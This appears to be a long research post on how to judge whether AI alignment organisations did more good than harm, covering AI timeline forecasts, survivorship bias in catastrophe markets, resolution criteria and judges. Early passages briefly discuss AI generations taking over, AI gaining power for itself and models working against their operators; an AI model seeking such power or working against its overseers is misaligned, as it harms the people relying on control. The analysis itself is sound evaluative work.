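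In the terms of process tracing, the prediction was a hoop test for the strategy. If existing methods had stopped improving, research on aligning them would have had little value. They kept improving, so the strategy passed, but a bad strategy built on the same prediction would have passed too. MIRI's mistakes are also limited evidence. Ngo thinks Christiano was right, and Yudkowsky wrong, about how gradually AI would advance. That should lower trust in Yudkowsky's other forecasts, but it doesn't test his claim about superhuman systems.

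The commenter then named the areas of safety research that seemed most real, including singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn) and theories of what makes something an agent. Ngo replied that none of this was the practical work people had promoted as prosaic alignment, and that none of it required hands-on work with language models. He argued that if these are the best examples of progress, they count against the strategy. This is a fair point against the commenter, but a supporter of practical work could choose other examples. For instance, another participant in these debates thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe.

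Under Ngo's second post, the leader of one of Anthropic's alignment teams pressed him on a similar point. Ngo suspected that most of what had gone better than expected was luck, and warned against treating it as proof of a good strategy. The team leader agreed that there had been plenty of luck, and that it was important to separate it from safety work that had been useful. He then sketched a plan in which companies build AI in successive generations, with one requirement being that no generation succeeds in taking over.

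Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing its plan was working until it failed. He thought a better criterion would be that no generation of AI should gain more power for itself than people gain from using it. An evaluator could check this for each generation and might find a violation well before any catastrophe, but would first need a way to measure who has control, which Ngo admits is the difficult part.

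## Setting the window when AI timelines are uncertain

How much an evaluator can learn in five years depends on when much more capable AI arrives. Suppose an organisation publishes a method in 2026 for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, and an evaluator has to judge in 2031 whether the organisation has done more good than harm. If such systems are still ten years away in 2031, five years will have been too short, because nobody will have used the method for its real purpose. If they arrive in 2028, five years will have been too long, because companies will already have decided whether to rely on the method, and donors whether to fund more work on it. Five years will also have been too long if the systems cause a catastrophe in 2029, because there may be nobody left to evaluate the organisation.

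### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The AI Futures Project published its newest forecasts in summer 2026. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The project's model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder sooner. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months, and the project's forecasts have become slightly earlier since. A reader commenting on the *Q2.5 2026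 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029.

A simple version of the project's model shows where such dates come from. Let s be the number of times faster that AI makes programmers at AI companies today, S the speed-up that would amount to an automated coder, and d the number of months in which s − 1 doubles. Then:

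months until the automated coder = d × log₂[(S − 1)/(s − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates that s is 2, S is 20 and d is 5 months. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending in spring 2028. But nobody has measured s well. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which would lengthen it to between 33 and 44 months. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

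The project also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is only modest support, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They now estimate that AI is advancing at 70–90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, up from about 65% in their earlier grading, though they have also changed which predictions they count.

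In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A weakly general AI is a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the maths section of an American university entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. The general system would have to pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

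The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such AI exists. The dates in the table are conditional on this happening.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Assumption |
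|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as the top experts | Median before early 2029 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
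| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they are for different events and rest on different assumptions. A company could have an automated coder that can't assemble a model car, so Halstead and the Metaculus forecasters could all be right. The AI Futures forecasts assume that governments don't slow AI development, so the same forecasters would probably give later dates if they allowed for a slowdown. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone with the median expert's views would see an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, even odds of AGI by 2050, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 only about 40%.

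Different definitions and assumptions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. Kokotajlo's definition of expert-level AI is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, yet he expects it about twenty years sooner. He and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, use the same model and definitions, but their forecasts have not converged. When the reader who commented on the update asked about this, one of the forecasters agreed it was somewhat concerning.

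None of these milestones is transformative AI, meaning a change as large as the industrial revolution. A system could pass Metaculus's easier tests while most people's lives stayed the same. Whoever sets the window should choose the milestone that matters for the organisation's claims. AI control becomes important once models can work against their operators, which could happen around the time an automated coder arrives. MIRI's central claim concerns superhuman systems, so that claim would be tested later. If the window runs from October 2026 to October 2031, Halstead's figures imply at least a 60% chance of an automated coder within it, while the institute's median dates for AGI are more than fifteen years after the window closes.

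### The verdicts a window can produce

Suppose that transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Assume also that nothing else can cause such a catastrophe and that nobody is left to judge after one.

In 25% of cases, transformative AI has arrived by the time of the judgement. In a fifth of these (5% of all cases), people haven't survived it, so there is no verdict. In the other 20%, the judge can see that it has arrived and that people have survived. In the remaining 75%, it hasn't arrived, and she has only indicators, which are things she can observe in place of effects she can't. Examples are the number of companies that use the organisation's method and how the method performs on the AI models in use at the time.

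A longer window would make her more likely to see the outcome, but it would also make it more likely that there is no verdict. The next table is based on a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives in any five-year period, if it hasn't arrived before then.

| Window | No verdict | Verdict with the outcome in view | Verdict on indicators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 10 years | 9% | 35% | 56% |
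| 15 years | 12% | 46% | 42% |

Even these figures overstate how much the judge will know, because if AI arrives a month before the deadline, she will know little about how things will turn out. If it takes two years to find out, and arrival is equally likely at any time during the five years, she has to give her verdict in the middle of the transition in 10% of cases. The share of cases in which she knows that people came through it safely falls from 20% to 12%.

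### Verdicts that only survivors can give

Since only survivors can give verdicts, the verdicts will favour the organisation. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that an organisation is net good. If transformative AI arrives, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the organisation is net good and 30% if it is harmful. When arrival has a probability of 25%, the chance of surviving the window is 97.5% in the first case and 92.5% in the second. If she learns only that people have survived, her new probability is:

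(0.60 × 0.975) / (0.60 × 0.975 + 0.40 × 0.925) = 61.3%

If arrival is certain, the chances of survival are 90% and 70%, and the same calculation gives 65.9%.

An observer in a world that survives transformative AI is right to raise her estimate that the organisation was net good, because survival is evidence. But the verdicts people get to see are not a fair sample, because nobody is left to judge the worlds that end in catastrophe. Imagine 1,000 worlds like this one in which transformative AI is certain to arrive. The organisation is net good in 600 and harmful in 400. Catastrophe ends 60 of the good cases and 120 of the harmful ones. A perfect judge would rate the organisation net good in 540 of the 820 surviving worlds, or 65.9%, even though the share across all 1,000 is 60%.

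The effect is this large only because the organisation in the example changes the risk by 20 percentage points. Survival remains very weak evidence about an organisation that changes the risk only slightly.

A judge who looks only at results can overlook serious risks. Suppose an organisation publishes research that has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe that nobody survives, and otherwise makes AI products slightly more useful. Anyone left to judge the results would judge them favourably, although most people would think the gamble a terrible one. The judge therefore has to estimate the risks the organisation took, including those that came to nothing, just as airlines investigate near misses.

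### Betting on a catastrophe

A trader who bets on catastrophe can't collect if she is right. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold questions with this problem, including one on how AI will kill everyone if it does. A commenter wrote that the prices in many of these markets therefore amount to "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's play money.

Suppose a trader believes there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2031, and a NO share, which pays 1 if there is no catastrophe, costs 0.80. She should buy it even though the price matches her odds, because it pays out in every future in which she can spend the money. She should still buy at 0.95, unless she can earn more elsewhere. A trader who put the risk at 50% would have the same reason to buy. If everyone traded this way, the price of a YES share would fall close to zero whatever they believed, so a low price in such a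 market is not evidence that the risk is low.

Markets on organisations have a milder form of the problem. In the example where transformative AI is certain to arrive, a trader thinks there is a 54% chance that the organisation is net good and people survive, and a 28% chance that it is harmful and people survive. If she ignores the futures in which she can't spend her winnings, YES is worth 54/82, or 0.659, to her, even though she thinks the organisation has only a 60% chance of being net good. The 83% price on Redwood is likewise conditional on the market's creator being alive in 2028 to give an opinion.

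A question can state this condition openly. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a Manifold market with answers by Yudkowsky, traders bet on what the reason will be if the outcome is okay. "Okay" means that existing people don't die or suffer some other awful fate, and that the future has at least 20% of the value it could have had. In one copy of the market, the leading answer, at 17%, was that something like training a model on human data and then using RLHF to make it kind "just works". That 17% is conditional on an okay outcome, so if the chance of an okay outcome is 50%, the chance of getting one for this reason is 8.5%. Traders would be alive to collect their winnings, provided somebody could measure what share of the future's possible value people had achieved.

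When a bet uses real money, the person predicting catastrophe can be paid before it happens. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so somebody who badly needed $100 might accept them without expecting a catastrophe. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay.

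A loan like this can settle whether a catastrophe has happened, but not who was responsible. Kendiukhov also created a prediction market on which organisation will be primarily responsible for developing an AI that wipes out humanity, but if that happened, nobody would be left to investigate which organisation it was.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The length of the window can change the verdict even when the judge is in no danger. In the 1960s, two parts of the US government studied where new technology came from. They looked back over different periods and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

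The Defense Department went first, with Project Hindsight. Its teams examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. They compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job to find new technology in the later one. They then traced that technology back to what they called events, each made up of a new idea and the work to test it. Each team had about three months per system and considered only contributions made after the Second World War (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project Hindsight*, 1969).

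The teams found 710 events, and in 61% of them the researchers had been working towards a specific requirement for a system. The Defense Department had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the knowledge it used, although industry and other agencies had paid for almost 40% of research in the same fields. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* that the improvements came from many innovations working together, and that only 10% of these existed when engineers designed the older system. The teams attributed only a few events to basic science. An early version of the findings described as very small the contribution of recent undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. The Defense Department rewrote the passage after agencies that supported basic research expressed concern.

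The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology studied five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). They traced some of them back to the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with research on crystals in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the 1950s.

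About 70% of the events in TRACES were non-mission research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge. This work was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had taken place, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones (research aimed at a particular use).

From these figures, we can estimate the effect of a shorter window. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission research, and a 20-year limit would have kept 21 of them. It would also have kept at least 19 of the other 30 (62%), assuming that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The share of non-mission research would therefore have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is no longer a large majority but still a substantial part of the total.

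The rest of the disagreement must have other causes. Project Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons, while TRACES studied new civilian technologies, which probably owe more to recent science. Hindsight's definition of an event could miss science that had no immediate engineering use. TRACES let each team classify events more freely, and a loose reading of its categories could have inflated the count for basic research. Hindsight also counted every event equally, although one of its few events from basic science was the transistor, which made modern computers possible. Each study's answer also suited the agency that paid for it.

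The number of events Hindsight's teams found fell as they approached the 20-year limit. Hindsight's defenders reasonably argue that it should have risen if the limit had cut off a lot of important work. But the fall shows only that the kind of work the teams were finding had become rare by then. In TRACES, basic research peaked right at Hindsight's 20-year limit. According to Hindsight's own final report, directed basic research took about nine years to appear in a system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. According to the report's preface, the study did not examine the role of basic science.

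An evaluator who judges every alignment organisation after five years will probably repeat this mistake. Five years is long enough to see whether companies use a group's tests, but it may be too short for a mathematical theory of how AI systems reason to become useful. Delays may be shorter in AI than in weapons development. Christiano was working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, and ChatGPT made the method famous in 2022, which just fits within five years. Still, an evaluator comparing applied and theoretical groups should estimate how long each kind of work normally takes to have an effect, and not count a lack of early results equally against both.

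### Choosing a deadline

A judge could review the organisation every year or two and publish her current probability that it is net good, rather than give a single verdict at the end. If AI advances quickly, donors would then have an estimate to use before the five years are over. However, each review takes work, and an organisation that expects one every year has a reason to choose projects that produce results within a year. A judge who has praised an organisation three times may also find it hard to change her mind.

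A review also might not give her a clearer idea of when powerful AI will arrive. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If arrival started to look later, the possible dates would spread over more years.

The deadline could instead depend on an event. For example, it could fall one year after the first public announcement of an automated coder. The judge could then see how the organisation's work held up on the kind of system it was meant for. But the event might be decades away or never happen, and traders would not know when they could get their money back. People might also disagree about whether it had happened, because the automated coder is defined by what a company would prefer to do, and a company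 could reach that point without telling anybody. If the event came next year, a new organisation would have had hardly any time to do good. Setting a latest possible date would limit the wait, but if the event had not happened by then, the judge would again have to rely on indicators.

An earlier milestone leaves more time to reach a verdict before anything goes badly wrong, but how much more is unclear. Halstead forecast that the gap between an automated coder and expert-level AI could last anywhere from a few months to more than ten years.

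A question writer could also ask two questions, one that counts only if the milestone arrives within five years and one that counts only if it doesn't. The site would cancel all trades on the other question. This separates an organisation's usefulness in a world with powerful AI from its usefulness in a world still waiting for it. Suppose traders give the organisation a 70% chance of a favourable verdict if AI arrives and people survive, and 55% if it doesn't arrive. With the earlier probabilities of 20% and 75% for those two cases, the chance that a verdict is favourable is:

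(0.20 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.55) / 0.95 = 58%

Using two markets divides traders' attention, when many Manifold markets already have too few traders. A trader in the arrival market also has a 75% chance of waiting five years only to get her stake back.

Conditional prices are also easy to misread, because the early arrival of AI is itself some evidence that an organisation accused of speeding it up did so. Suppose the chance that an organisation is net good is 60%, and that AI has a 24% chance of arriving in the window if the organisation is net good and 28% if it is harmful. If AI does arrive in the window, the chance that the organisation is net good falls to 56%. This drop reflects only the suspicion that the organisation helped to bring AI forward, but a reader might take it to mean that the organisation's safety methods would fail on powerful AI. The drop would be tiny for a small organisation,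 but might not be for a leading AI company.

Another option is to let the judge answer "undetermined". This is more honest than forcing her to choose when the evidence is poor, but it also makes it easy for her to avoid a difficult verdict, especially if she has friends at the organisation. If she gave this answer in half the cases where she has only indicators, then with the probabilities above, the question would produce a yes or no only 57.5% of the time. If the site returns everyone's stakes whenever the answer is "undetermined", traders have less reason to study the organisation. If "undetermined" has its own shares, they have a reason to study the judge's habits instead. Rules on how uncertain she must be before giving this answer would help with both problems.

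A final review after ten or fifteen years would include work that takes longer to show results, and would more often come after powerful AI has arrived. But it would be little use to a donor who has to decide this year, and it would weaken the incentive to trade. Suppose YES costs 0.83 and a trader thinks the true chance is 90%. Her expected total return is about 8%, which is 1.6% a year over five years but only about 0.5% a year over fifteen. The lower return would hardly justify the time needed to read the organisation's papers.

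People also lose track of the evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that it was hard to learn much from old forecasts covering ten years or more, because they were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be hard to find. Project Hindsight's teams had to rely on hundreds of people searching old files and their own memories. A final review is therefore worth planning only if somebody keeps good records from the start and sets money aside for it. Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant after only three years, and nobody has found the result.

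For most five-year questions, a sensible compromise would be a short review each year, an earlier verdict if an agreed milestone is reached, and a fixed date by which the market must pay out. The judge could still reassess the organisation after ten years without making traders wait. If she changed her mind, the traders would keep their winnings, and donors would learn how far to trust future five-year verdicts.

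## Writing the resolution criteria and choosing the judge

A deadline is little use unless the question also defines what counts as YES and who decides. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes two main ways questions go wrong. A question can be ambiguous, leaving people unsure which answer the facts support, or misaligned, with a clear answer that doesn't tell its author what they wanted to know.

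Gil's example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not comment on intelligence matters, so everyone who had predicted the launch lost. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly. The arbiter who settled the bet was not certain afterwards that the decision was right.

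Fixing one of these problems often causes the other. "Has the organisation done more good than harm?" is the right question, but the answer depends on the judge. "Have three leading AI companies adopted its safety test?" is much clearer, but the answer could be yes for an organisation that did harm, for instance if the companies released dangerous models sooner because the models had passed. Gil suggests that some ambiguity can help if everyone trusts the arbiter to follow the spirit of the question.

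### A fixed list of indicators

With a fixed list of indicators, traders know exactly what they are betting on, and nobody's friendships affect the answer. But people can manipulate the indicators. Gil repeats a story about a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and promised more if he deleted some tweets. He deleted many, and several traders made over $10,000. An alignment organisation could similarly ask a friendly company to announce that it had adopted a test it hardly used.

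Some indicators depend on what an interested party chooses to say. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* resolves NO unless there is an official statement or a clear consensus among the company's senior leaders by January 2031. It would therefore resolve NO even if the company had serious doubts but kept quiet about them.

Two markets on OpenAI's Superalignment team show how a clause about something easy to observe can end up determining how a question resolves. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, a market on Manifold, covered breakthroughs made before 2027. Its creator wanted something about as important for alignment as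 the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, was for deep learning. The creator gave examples, such as finding and editing the part of GPT-3 that does addition, and promised not to bet because the criteria were subjective.

Traders on Manifold argued about this standard in the comments. One thought the work on GPT-3's addition would be impressive but not a significant breakthrough in solving alignment. Another would have bet on YES based on the title alone, because they expected OpenAI to call at least one advance extremely important, but they thought the rules set a far higher bar.

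Nobody had to settle that argument, because the rules also said that the answer would be NO if the team dissolved first. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and the market resolved as NO on 17 May, more than two and a half years early. About three weeks later OpenAI published research by members of the team that broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million simpler patterns. Most people would probably not compare that to the Transformer, but it came too late to count either way. An alignment organisation can close after doing a great deal of good, or last for decades while doing harm.

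### The author or a named outsider

The question's author is the easiest judge to arrange, and knows what they meant to ask. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, wrote and judged a market mentioned earlier, Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should*, about how much priority the alignment of automated AI research deserved. To resolve it YES, he had to think that more AI safety researchers should work on this problem than on any other. A copy of the market from before he settled it shows a price of 52%.

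Pfau had sold his own shares and said he would not trade again. He took extra time to think before choosing NO, doubting that the area had room for as many researchers as interpretability. He thought that if so many people switched to AI control that they outnumbered interpretability researchers, the result would be net bad, because the field would lose too much other work. He also saw an argument for YES. If interpretability succeeded, people might use it to make automated research safe, and his rules counted theoretical work whose most likely first application was automated research, but he decided that the spirit of the question was narrower. He called the question very hard and said NO reflected his view only "marginally better".

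Pfau was a very careful judge, and he knew his own opinions better than anyone. Even so, traders had to guess how he would interpret his own wording. Someone judging their own question about an organisation's net effect would have the same freedom of interpretation, but would not be the best authority on the answer.

A well-known outside judge has a reputation to protect and a written record that traders can study. In the other Superalignment market, Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, Yudkowsky's record made the answer very predictable. One trader could not think of an uncertain market that deserved a lower price. Another asked whether the "core technical challenges" were those that OpenAI saw or those that Yudkowsky saw, and the creator said Yudkowsky's. The trader replied that the answer might then already be NO, since OpenAI was working on the challenges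 as it saw them. The creator did not want to close the market early for that reason, even with Yudkowsky's support.

Yudkowsky never gave a verdict in the market's discussion. The creator resolved the market as NO on 20 May, treating something Yudkowsky had retweeted as a good enough sign of his opinion, and asked him to say if this was wrong. He very probably did think the answer was NO. But anyone writing a question that depends on a named person should get that person's written agreement to answer it and should name a substitute. This market had no substitute, and the creator said it would be cancelled if Yudkowsky died.

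### Panels and surveys

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's odd opinion and can include both supporters and critics. It also takes more time and money than a single judge, and it can still be biased if its members have the same interests. Credit default swaps, for example, pay out when a company or country fails to pay its debts, and committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has happened. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto, reports that critics have accused these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

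Letting more people vote on an answer does not fix a vague word in the question. Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, lets anyone put down a deposit to challenge a proposed answer. Holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on disputed answers, and those with more tokens get more votes. One disputed market, with over $200 million in trading, was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders decided on NO. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that angry traders blamed concentrated voting power and subjective interpretation, while a founder of UMA denied any manipulation.

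A survey of researchers would dilute the influence of a small group of friends only if the respondents formed their opinions independently. Alignment experts can be expected to have their own opinion on whether alignment techniques are sufficient, which is the subject of Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), with a median forecast of 30.6%. Far fewer will know what a particular organisation did, and many of those who answer may be repeating what they heard from the same few people, so a survey of 200 researchers could reflect the opinions of only five.

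The question writer also has to say who counts as a researcher and what happens if only a tenth of them reply. A survey may still be a useful check on a panel. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* plans to compare a panel's answers with those of the wider alignment community, partly because people disagree about where that community stands. If a panel's verdict on an organisation were very different from the survey result, somebody should find out whether the panel knew more or was just closer to the organisation.

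### How often questions go wrong

Estimates of how often forecasting questions go wrong vary widely. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) found formal disputes in only 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. Disputes were much more common in markets where someone had to interpret events.

| What settles the market | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| An automatic price feed | 0.08% |
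| A sports official | 0.15% |
| The market's description alone | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether somebody mentions a keyword | 1.64% |
| An entertainment-industry source | 3.79% |

The last figure comes from only 18 disputes. The disputed markets had 8.6% of the trading volume, so disputes tend to affect markets that people care about. A formal challenge costs money, so the count leaves out traders who thought a rule was unclear but didn't challenge the answer.

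*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of questions on Metaculus, where moderators review questions before publication, have been cancelled. Pfau, an experienced trader, guessed that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold were ambiguous enough to change his probability by more than 10%. His figures are impressions rather than a count, and they concern unclear wording, which often never leads to a dispute, but they cover AI questions specifically. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on the top AI model of the month whose wording specified a model, a date and a time but no leaderboard.

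Pfau made his guesses in a discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful*, which concerns Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The rules of a Polymarket question on the election named official information from Venezuela as the primary source. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, but the opposition published more believable figures showing that its own candidate had won. The market, with about $6 million at stake, resolved in favour of the opposition's candidate.

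One commenter thought a dispute rate of about 5% was tolerable, because traders can allow for it and the mistakes mostly cancel out over many markets. The post's author compared such a market to a share that has a 95% chance of following Google's stock and a 5% chance of following the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. People could still trade it, but they would not know why the price fell. The commenter's argument works for someone with money in thousands of markets, but it is little help to a donor who wants to know about one organisation.

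Better wording helps to a limited extent. Mahrous compared disputed markets with similar undisputed ones and found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause about unusual events had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, probably because question writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, those whose clauses were more complete had fewer disputes. These associations don't prove that rewriting a question prevents a dispute. When Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict disputes from the rules alone, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They concluded that disputes mostly arise from unexpected events and conflicting reports.

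### Language models as judges

A language model with a fixed, published instruction has some advantages as a judge. It is cheap, it can read thousands of pages, and traders can run the same instruction beforehand to see how the model answers.

Language models are fairly good at settling ordinary questions. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent settle 1,499 questions, with a different model deciding when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled, but the system identified only one. The three agents alone would not have cancelled any of the 1,499. This failure to cancel questions is worrying for judging alignment organisations, because the evidence will often be too weak to support either YES or NO.

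The agents also struggled to show that something had not happened. In one case they had to check whether the US Treasury had added at least five people or entities linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. They wrongly treated a lack of search results as an answer, when they needed to check the list itself. Much of the good an alignment organisation does, such as preventing an accident, also leaves no search results.

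Using several models adds little accuracy. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models were shown one another's arguments and answered again, accuracy fell to 76.1%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models had given confidently. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies.

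Kota suggests letting models settle a question only if they all agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. In his data, this rule would have settled 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, in which a model assesses each piece of evidence and traders can stake money to challenge its decision. The paper concedes that everything still depends on one model.

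Disputed questions are a harder test. On 259 disputed Polymarket questions, the best model in the study by Wen and colleagues agreed with the final decision 89.6% of the time, and the worst 71.4%. Token holders made those decisions by vote and may have got some wrong, so a correct answer could have been counted as an error. The worst model gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of the questions, so consistency is not enough to show that a judge is accurate.

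All of these questions had accepted answers, but the net effects of alignment organisations have none, so nobody can measure a model's accuracy in judging them. The companies that make the best models also compete with, employ or pay many of the people under review, and it would be odd to let Anthropic's model decide whether Anthropic has been good for the world. An organisation could also write its website to get a favourable verdict from the model. For now, a language model is better suited to checking facts for the judge, such as which companies use a method and when they started using it.

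### Knowing how things turned out

A human judge who looks back after five years knows much of what happened, which makes it hard to remember how uncertain things once were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result, told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but the effect remained.

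This hindsight bias is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. A 2004 review of 95 studies found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate. In 2021 a team repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again.

Hindsight bias is a particular problem for estimating the counterfactual. Suppose an organisation invents a method that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points. Beforehand, informed people gave a 34% chance that somebody else would have invented it just as soon, so the organisation deserves an expected credit of 0.066 points. If the invention looks inevitable five years later and the judge raises that chance to 57%, the credit falls to 0.043 points. The same bias would lead her to blame the organisation too little for inventing a dangerous technique. In this example the bias reduces both credit and blame,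 so it makes the organisation seem less important rather than better or worse.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more favourably because it turned out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies published in 1988. In the first, 20 students read cases with good or bad results and rated each decision on a seven-point scale. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students had all the relevant information the doctor had, but they still tended to rate the same decision higher when it turned out well. Students who were asked whether results should affect their ratings said no. A 2023 replication with 692 people found a larger effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

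A judge of the net effect should take results into account, since they are part of what she is judging. Using them to assess how sensibly the organisation acted is outcome bias. She can reduce this bias by giving one mark for the decision, based only on what people could have known at the time, and another for its effects. The organisation in the earlier example, which published a dangerous technique and was lucky, would get a low mark for the decision and a neutral one for its effects. Only the mark for effects should decide how the market resolves.

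Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Asking them to explain how things could have gone differently works somewhat better. In a 1988 study, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less of the bias than those who did not. The judge can also use forecasts and reasons recorded at the start of the window, instead of relying on memory of how things looked in 2027. But the people who recorded them may have been biased in other ways, and the record will leave out some things that later mattered.

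### Friends, jobs and changing values

The field is so small that few people both know an alignment organisation well and have no ties to it. Excluding everyone with ties would leave a panel that first had to learn basic concepts such as AI control. Pfau promised not to trade in the market, which deals with the simplest conflict, a financial stake in it. Ties can also be personal, like the friendships and family connections around Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. For conflicts other than a market stake, a question writer can require panel members to disclose their ties and can balance supporters with critics.

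Judges also change over five years. A judge should change her verdict if she learns that a method doesn't work, but her values may change too. Suppose that in 2027 she cares only about preventing catastrophe, but by 2031 a relative is seriously ill and she also cares a lot about faster medical research. She might now approve of an organisation that sped up AI, although she has learned nothing new about it. Traders in a market like Pfau's would be trying to predict that change, but it is noise in a market on an organisation's effect. The rules should therefore specify which effects count, so that the judge's new values don't change the question.

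### A model criterion

The following criterion is for a question that opens on 1 January 2027. The question is: "Did the organisation do more good than harm?"

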